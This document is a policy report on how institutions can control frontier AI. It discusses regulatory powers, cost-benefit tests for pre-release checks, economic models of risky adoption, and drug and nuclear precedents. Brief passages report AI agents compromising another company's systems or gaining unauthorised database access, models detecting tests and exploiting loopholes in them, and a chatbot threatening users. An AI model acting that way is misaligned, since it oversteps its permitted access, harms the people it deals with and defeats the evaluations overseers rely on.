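# How institutions can control AI: preventing disaster without blocking useful progress

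## What does it take for a society to control AI?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Only a few firms can pay for the computing power and specialists this takes. The leading ones are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put the best Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

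Societies govern such companies through institutions. Legislatures pass laws. Regulators, public bodies with legal power to set or enforce rules on companies, apply those laws. Auditors check what the companies do, and courts settle disputes. International bodies try to coordinate policy between countries. Nearly all laws specific to frontier models date from 2024 or later, so most of these institutions are learning how to govern AI companies while the models change.

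### What the models can do, and what is at stake

Two years ago most people knew AI as a research aid and image maker. In December the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that frontier models now solve long problems with many steps on their own and write their own internal code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, reported in February that AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By October OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though people still run the research. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the February one concerns reliable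 success and OpenAI's is an average over its own work. Within that average, completion rates ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

AI also helps to build new AI. *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (Marketplace, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years. METR estimates that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which is a problem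 for any rule that takes effect when a model passes a certain test score.

Four harms dominate the debate, and cyberattack has the most real-world evidence. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws across major operating systems without help. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws, and nobody knows yet whether attackers or defenders gain more.

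Biological weapons are a more uncertain case. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It is hard to judge how much the need for materials and laboratory equipment still holds novices back.

Expert assessments of loss of control have changed more in the past year than those of any other AI harm. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In February, the safety report's experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it. By September, after agents under test at OpenAI had compromised parts of another company's systems, the panel found that the three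 conditions researchers had warned about (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together outside a laboratory. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety.

The last harm is concentration of power. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the panel's earlier warning that AI could put powerful systems in the hands of very few governments and companies. The United States holds 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China holds 15%, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Regulation can reduce this harm or make it worse, because a government that can license or halt frontier models gains considerable power over whoever depends on them. Most lawmakers have not addressed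 it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six US state bills and finds that all of them cover mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, most also cover loss of control, and none covers any other harm. The current bills count an event as catastrophic at 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

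A bad rule could also deprive people of AI's benefits. *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, in The Citizen, lists some from the UN panel's July report. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. Radiologists have detected breast cancer earlier with AI. In self-driving chemistry laboratories, AI agents have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. A law confined to general-purpose frontier models would probably not affect AlphaFold, because it is a specialised system. The chemistry agents are closer to the kind of system that such a law could delay.

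### Control of a model and control by an institution

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control of AI from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor the system, limit what it does and switch it off. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the ability and authority to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the action while stopping still changes the outcome, and reverse it where possible. Those people must also answer for any failure to act. A right to warn, audit or recommend is not enough for institutional control.

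To control AI, a society needs both the technical means to shut a system down and the legal authority to order it. A developer may have an off switch that works perfectly while nobody outside the firm has the right to order its use. A court may also order a shutdown but be unable to enforce it because copies of the model are running on machines nobody can trace. This problem is clearest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily, so most of the control has to come before release.

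Outsiders have made the most progress on detection, but even there they depend on the company's goodwill. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually deep access but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but it means readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR also had no power to stop anything, whatever it found. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which companies build and decide, evaluators look and warn, investors mostly reward speed, governments regulate only within their own borders, and no structure connects the people who can check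 what companies do with the people who can stop it.

Under their definition, people are accountable for failing to stop a dangerous system but face no matching penalty for stopping a useful one. They want anyone who says no to be protected from punishment, as Toyota protects assembly workers who halt the whole factory. They leave the amount of evidence needed for a stop to a later contract between the companies and their supervisor. An institution could therefore meet every part of the definition and still block a great deal of useful work.

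### Who does what

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows the usual division of labour between a legislature and an agency. The state legislature decided which companies the law covers and what they owe the public, and the governor signed it in December 2025. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services is responsible for running it, while the Attorney General has announced a separate unit for enforcement in AI cases.

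Legislatures rarely write the technical detail themselves. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to take four extra steps: evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents, and protect the models against attack. Companies look to a voluntary Code of Practice and to technical standards, some of them unfinished, for how to do this in practice. Standards bodies write down how to test a system or manage a risk, but companies have to follow these documents only when a law or contract requires it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with five developers. The government has since renamed it CAISSI, a name that includes "Super Intelligence", according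 to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

Auditors compare what a company does with what the law, or its own published plan, requires. Courts hear appeals from companies that think a regulator has gone too far, and they can also hold the decisive power themselves. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could halt the model only by persuading a federal judge. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it takes time and means proving in court a harm that has not happened yet.

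On paper, many countries have filled these roles. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against judging a country by its best-known law, because a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to determine how it works, and voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute but carry no penalty. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) supports this warning. It reviewed public records in 24 countries and found that most were fairly well supplied with institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for controlling how companies deploy AI. Institutions need these arrangements to detect problems and stop them.

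### The ladder of powers

A regulator's powers range from mild to drastic, and the mildest is requiring disclosure. A disclosure law lets a developer build and release what it likes, but requires it to publish a safety framework, which is its plan for finding and limiting severe risks, and to file an incident report when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm. In *Regulating the Frontier*, Bailey (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure costs little, but it does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system.

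An audit adds an outside check on whether a developer follows its plan. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired a working group on the EU's code, says companies should not "grade their own homework". Drafts of the New York and California laws required outside checks, but both states dropped the requirement before the final text. Illinois kept its version. Some reformers want government to license private checkers, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside checkers who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

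Binding standards go further. They set out what a developer must do, with penalties for a breach. The EU's four duties are standards of this kind. Under pre-release approval, nobody may release a model until a public body has cleared it. The White House briefly explored a similar requirement after Mythos, but the order it issued in June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

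Shutdown powers apply to systems already in use. California's 2024 bill S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, though some members of Congress now want a "kill switch". The strictest control is a ban, which forbids a whole class of systems regardless of what their makers can show about safety. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence.

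The order matters because the mild powers depend on the strong ones to be effective. Rosenbacke and colleagues have bank supervision in mind as a model. A supervisor starts with a question, moves to a warning and then an order, and can finally withdraw the bank's licence. Nearly all problems are resolved at the lower steps because everyone knows what comes next. Scholars call this approach responsive regulation. It fails when nobody believes the regulator will take the last step. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. A regulator also needs the mild powers, because if its only tool is a ban, it must choose between doing nothing and doing too much.

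### The position in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Besides the June scheme and CAISI's testing, it has a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed in September. Several bills in Congress would go further, and Democrats take over both chambers in January. Some states have passed their own laws. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, lists California's, in force since January 2026, New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, and one in Illinois that requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has so far rested on an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that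 none of these is a statute. In the European Union, the AI Office and national authorities began to use their enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026). China has binding rules on generative AI, algorithms and content, and South Korea has a comprehensive statute. Britain relies mostly on its existing regulators, Japan's 2025 act carries no penalties for private companies, and Singapore prefers guidance. An international regulator is still only a proposal, though 22 countries declared in September that AI must stay under human control and, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, indicated that it needs an independent supervisory body.

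Whatever powers a country chooses, its regulator will sometimes be wrong. It can make a false approval, letting through a system that then does serious harm, or a false block, stopping or delaying a system that would have done more good than harm. Tighter rules tend to reduce false approvals but increase false blocks, and the evidence that would settle a case often arrives late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or be too late if they wait for proof. The regulator also faces pressure because it depends on developers for much of its information and answers to politicians who want the growth and tax revenue that AI brings. Over time the industry may come to steer the rules towards its own interest and away from the public's, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

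## How should a regulator weigh a disaster it allows against a benefit it blocks?

Wrongly approving a product and wrongly blocking one can do the public equal harm, but the official responsible usually suffers more for the wrongful approval. Most of the evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before they can be sold. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, attributes the difference to how visible the victims are. If a newly approved drug kills a child, reporters interview the parents and Congress holds hearings, but if a child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the parents may never learn that the drug exists. According to CEI's *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure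 to approve a drug.

Both sources want a weaker agency, and Schmidt's remark is decades old. Organised patients can also put pressure on an agency over a false block. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviews drugs faster when the disease has richer patient groups and more media coverage. In July 2026 a statement in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) attacked the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a trial that advocates and scientists thought unethical. A wrongly blocked AI developer has lawyers, investors and millions of customers who know what they are missing, so an AI regulator may feel less pressure towards caution than a drug regulator does.

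The FDA's critics also say that mistaken approvals get corrected, because harm leads to complaints, lawsuits and a review, while a mistaken block can last for years unnoticed. This is a good argument for drugs, because a company can withdraw them. It is weaker for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, and it fails for a disaster that society does not survive.

### A test for a pre-release check

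Suppose a government requires an outside check before the release of each frontier model. The check pays if

**p·q·L > d·B + f·(1 − p)·V**

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, where p is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if nobody checked it, q is the share of dangerous models that the check catches, and L is the loss from a disaster. The right side is the benefit that the public loses because of the check. The check delays every model by d days, and the public loses B in benefits for each day of delay. The check also wrongly blocks a fraction f of the safe models, which make up 1 − p of the total, and each blocked model would have been worth V.

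In an invented example, a disaster costs $1 trillion and the check catches 60% of dangerous models. The check delays each model by 30 days at $10 million a day, which costs $300 million. It also wrongly blocks 1% of safe models, each worth $5 billion, which adds about $50 million per model and brings the total to about $350 million. If p is the probability that a model would cause the disaster, the check prevents an expected loss of $600 billion multiplied by p. The check is therefore worth its cost when p is above about 0.058%, or one chance in 1,700. The public gains about $5.7 billion per model if p is 1% and loses about $290 million if p is 0.01%.

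The break-even point moves a great deal when one number changes and the others stay put:

| Change to the example | Chance of disaster above which the check pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.058% |
| Disaster costs $10 trillion | 0.0058% |
| Disaster costs $100 billion | 0.58% |
| Disaster costs $1 billion | 54% |
| Check catches 10% of dangerous models | 0.35% |
| Check takes 180 days | 0.31% |
| Check wrongly blocks 10% of safe models | 0.13% |

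The size of the disaster matters most. Several US bills define an event as catastrophic if it causes at least $1 billion in damage. At that size, a month's delay is justified only if the disaster is more likely than not. A check that causes such a delay makes sense for rare trillion-dollar disasters, but nobody has observed one.

The chance of disaster is no easier to estimate. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), cites a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%. Spread evenly over 100 model releases, that would be about 0.1% per release, and the check would be well worth its cost. A 5% risk would be about 0.05% per release, and the check would not quite be worth its cost, at least if the loss were only $1 trillion. Experts disagree by much more than a factor of two, and some reject such estimates altogether.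 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that they mean nothing without past data to calibrate them.

The detection rate is easier to measure, but it may be falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If the detection rate q falls from 60% to 10%, a disaster must be six times as likely to justify the check. Better tests are worth paying for even if someone cares only about speed, because they also reduce false alarms.

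Even a worthwhile check will look bad in practice. In the original example, the check breaks even when about six in every 10,000 models are dangerous. At that rate, it catches three or four of them and wrongly blocks about 100 safe ones. Nearly every company it stops would be right to say that its model was harmless, and nobody would see the disasters it prevented.

The formula leaves out the value of a dangerous model that the check rightly holds back, which might have cured diseases or written useful software before it did any harm. If that model was also worth $5 billion, counting its value barely changes the break-even point for a trillion-dollar disaster, but raises it from 5.8% to 11.5% for a $10 billion disaster. The formula also assumes that stopping one company prevents the disaster. If a rival releases a similar model three months later, the check has only delayed the danger by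 three months.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used US data on the burden of disease to weigh the harm of approving a drug that does not work against the harm of rejecting one that does. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. The paper found that the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore far too strict for some patients and slightly too lax for others. An AI regulator has no comparable statistics, but the same reasoning suggests adjusting the strictness of a check to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, considers both kinds of error when discussing which companies to audit and accepts that people will differ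 on which error they would rather tolerate.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The test treats release as a single decision, but a regulator can also wait and learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why this matters, using the example of developing wild land. Land left alone can still be built on later, but building on it destroys the wilderness for good. Option value is the economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open.

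Suppose a model is equally likely to be worth $100 billion a year or to cost $80 billion a year, and the choice covers two years. If release is irreversible, releasing now is worth $10 billion a year on average, or $20 billion in total. If the regulator waits a year, learns which kind of model it is and releases only a good one, the expected value is $50 billion. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing now also has a positive expected value. If the company can withdraw the model, however, releasing now is better than waiting. It brings an average of $10 billion in the first year and $50 billion in the second, because the company keeps only a good model on the market. And if nobody learns anything during the year, waiting only loses a year of benefits. The main question about a waiting period for new models is therefore who will use the time and what they will try to find out.

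In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring choices that are easy to correct.

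In the evidence dilemma of recent AI policy, the rule itself can also become entrenched, so some people conclude that governments should wait. When California's legislature passed S.B. 1047 in 2024, members of Congress wrote to the governor that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

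*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past evidence also doesn't include unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. And tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. That history is less conclusive than it looks, because it leaves out false alarms. The point about disclosure is harder to answer, because if only the companies hold the evidence, a government that waits for it lets them decide when the government can act.

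Events since then have weakened the case for waiting, at least in cybersecurity. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They see California's disclosure law as a way to ease the dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write later rules. Casper and colleagues want something similar, and even the researchers they criticise ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Both camps could accept a light rule on weak evidence, but they disagree about how much proof a ban or a long delay requires.

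### What the economic models assume and conclude

Acemoglu and Lensman worked out how fast an economy should adopt a powerful but possibly harmful technology. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, which does more damage the more powerful the technology is, and some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

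In one economic model of adopting a risky technology, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. The model's main example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back. The estimated risk falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. When damages are small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. Regulators could respond by taxing use or by keeping the technology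 out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

The weak point is the assumption about learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms show up only when people use the technology, so adopting it quickly is a way to find out about them. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 3 in each period if it proves harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a government should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If use reveals whether AI is harmful and the government can then reverse course, it should allow full adoption at once up to a chance of about 49%. Gans agrees that the argument for caution returns where adoption is irreversible.

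Which of them is right about frontier models depends on the harm. A developer can find out whether a model can write working cyberattacks without releasing it worldwide, but scams and effects on schoolchildren appear mostly once people use the model. This favours releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group, to gather some real-world evidence while the developer can still withdraw it.

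*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who does not know how a firm learns. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it may gain more than society when things go well or suffer less when they go badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This rule caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. A firm that stays below the cap does so to keep its own option of stopping, so the regulator loses nothing by letting it choose its pace there. The adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep later. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce a hard limit, which is most of the practical difficulty.

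In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's yearly consumption, and that ratio rises as people get richer. People should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10.

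How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money stops making people happier. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, a standard assumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, with consumption rising 55-fold and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has an upper limit, as many economic models assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, below today's 6, and society should stop at once under either assumption. Jones says he made up the risk figures, but the answer depends heavily on them, and any reasonable range of estimates includes both 1% and 2%. He finds that if AI also makes people live longer, they could reasonably accept much more danger, because it would save lives as well as risk them.

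### Precaution against permissionless innovation

The best-known form of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Supporters of strict AI rules often go further and want developers to prove first that their systems are safe.

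Their argument begins with the premise that some AI disasters would be both enormous and irreversible. Critics answer that very few systems could cause one and that developers can patch or withdraw most models, so the premise supports strict rules only for a handful of capabilities. The next premise is that the chance of such a disaster is more than negligible, even if nobody can measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that policymakers should not act on speculative numbers. But that does not show that the risk is small, and the lack of data undermines an assumption of zero risk as much as an assumption of 10%.

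Under precaution, the developer then bears the burden of proof, because it creates the risk and knows the most about it. The best objection is that nobody can prove a complex system safe, so a literal burden of proof would block everything. A workable rule has to specify what evidence is enough. The last premise is that delay does little harm because the benefits will still arrive later. But people who die waiting for a cure never receive it, and a software flaw that a blocked model would have found stays open. Jones's exception matters here because the premise gets weaker the more lives AI could save.

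The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the opposing view, permissionless innovation, which holds that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they cause serious harm. Its supporters argue that nobody can predict a technology's uses or harms, so society learns by trying, as it does in Gans's model. Critics reply that trial and error works only when the errors are small enough to survive and reverse. Supporters of permissionless innovation add that courts and existing laws against fraud, negligence and unsafe products can deal with harm after it happens. That works for ordinary harm, but a company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful.

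Defenders of permissionless innovation also argue that early rules become difficult to change and favour established companies, which can afford the paperwork. This is their best point, and giving rules expiry dates and narrow coverage only partly answers it. But once companies, schools and hospitals depend on an unregulated product, removing it also becomes as difficult as repealing a law.

I would not expect either principle to win outright, because each is persuasive about a different kind of harm.

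### When the loss is extinction

When the possible loss is human extinction, the pre-release test would justify a check on almost anything. A common US figure for the value of saving a life is about $10 million, so the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the check is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is more than about one in 140 million, and nobody can tell a risk that small from zero. If the loss counts as infinite, any chance of disaster justifies any restriction, including a permanent ban.

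Some people conclude that the sum is meaningless here because there are infinite losses on both sides. Blocking AI could also lead to extinction, for example if a blocked system would have stopped a pandemic. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued that societies should use ordinary cost-benefit sums for limited harms but refuse any risk of total ruin. That rule is clear, but it doesn't help when both choices carry some risk of ruin. Jones argues that the loss is finite, because people accept small risks of death for better lives. When he assumes that wellbeing is limited, his results favor caution, but not absolutely.

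A regulator can also avoid putting a price on extinction by limiting the risk directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who promises to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to limit how late any advance may arrive, so that a rival country does not catch up. Its scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed. A lab could instead put all its computing power into safety research for a while and then follow its normal development path. Because its computing power would have grown by then, development would need a smaller share, and the lab could use the rest for safety. In the scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

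Gan reports the risk and the cost side by side and leaves readers to decide how to weigh one against the other. Both guarantees hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and in practice somewhat more. Below that level, no rule can meet both. A ceiling on risk removes the need to put a value on extinction, but someone still has to estimate the monthly risk, and nobody has yet measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

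## What did earlier regulators do to safety and to innovation?

Regulators of drugs, reactors, aircraft, banks and software have made false approvals and false blocks for decades, and researchers have counted some of them. The counts are uneven because market data show lost products but not prevented disasters. The most convincing studies therefore examine cases where a regulator suddenly became weaker, stricter or faster while the industry around it stayed much the same.

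### Drugs

The FDA got its modern powers because of a disaster that the United States had largely escaped. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Under an older law, the FDA could already refuse a drug that its maker had not shown to be safe, but only within 180 days. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA never rejected thalidomide, which was still under review when its effects came to light. It also quotes two drug researchers who think the law that followed would not have kept the drug off the market.

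That law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, was mostly about expensive drugs that did not work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on them since 1959, and thalidomide helped him win the votes. The law required makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, let the FDA change or stop trials on patients, and removed the time limit on FDA reviews. Something similar could happen with AI, because legislators tend to respond to a disaster by passing a bill that is already written.

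Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new chemical drugs reaching the US market fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, he fitted a simple model to the years before it. In the model, companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors are rising, and fewer when many drugs are already on sale. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law. He checked this against Britain. The United States had introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 but only 0.52 in 1966–71. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was comparable to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

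Fifteen yearly observations are thin evidence for this conclusion. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model accounts for that drop, but with so few years of data it could easily miss another cause, such as companies becoming more careful after thalidomide. The article also doesn't address drug safety. And the waste that Kefauver complained about was real. By 1984, the FDA's review of drugs it had approved before 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Still, the British comparison is difficult to explain without giving the law some of the blame. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to attempts to judge drug regulation.

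By the late 1980s, the usual complaint about the FDA was that it was slow. In 1987 the median drug took 29 months to win approval, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and they credited the fees with about two-thirds of the fall.

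Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, compared the benefits of faster drug approval with the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. These figures suggest a net gain, but they leave out the harm from unsafe drugs that stayed on sale. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* adds that the calculation lumps all types of drug together. Carpenter and two colleagues also found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards.

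Some dangerous drugs reach the market even after careful testing. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 4.2% of the new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, and cites a figure of 2.9% for the United States. The Canadian share did not change over the two decades. Speed matters more in an emergency, and *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

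The FDA's power depends on controlling the point at which drugs go on sale. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours strong regulation of the industry, notes that AI has no comparable point of control. Some companies build systems only for themselves, and others buy a model and adapt it. Frontier developers also use new models in their own research before any customer has access, so a check at the point of sale would come too late for some of the risks that worry people most. Proposals to license AI like a drug have to place the check earlier.

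### Nuclear power

Under federal regulation, American nuclear power has had a good safety record but very high costs, and people still argue about how much of the cost is the regulator's fault. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave the regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor. In the worst accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

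The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that companies and regulators had come to equate following a huge body of rules with safety. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio reactor 18 months earlier, but nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

Construction costs meanwhile rose several-fold. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compared countries and found that costs rose much less steeply in France and fell in South Korea, so reactors are not inevitably expensive. Critics replied that the figures leave out interest, which is a large expense when construction takes a decade, and that the Korean numbers had not been independently audited.

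Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, had more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Regulation could still have added to the soft costs, because when a rule changes during construction, engineers have to redraw plans while workers wait, and that expense is counted as supervision. But regulation clearly wasn't the only cause of overruns. In 2012 the NRC gave two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia a single licence to build and operate, and they were still finished about seven years late at more than twice the original budget.

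Under the old two-licence system, a utility could build an entire nuclear plant and then be unable to use it. A Long Island utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor but never ran it commercially, largely because local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan. A frontier AI developer would face the same risk if it spent billions training a model before learning what evidence the regulator wanted.

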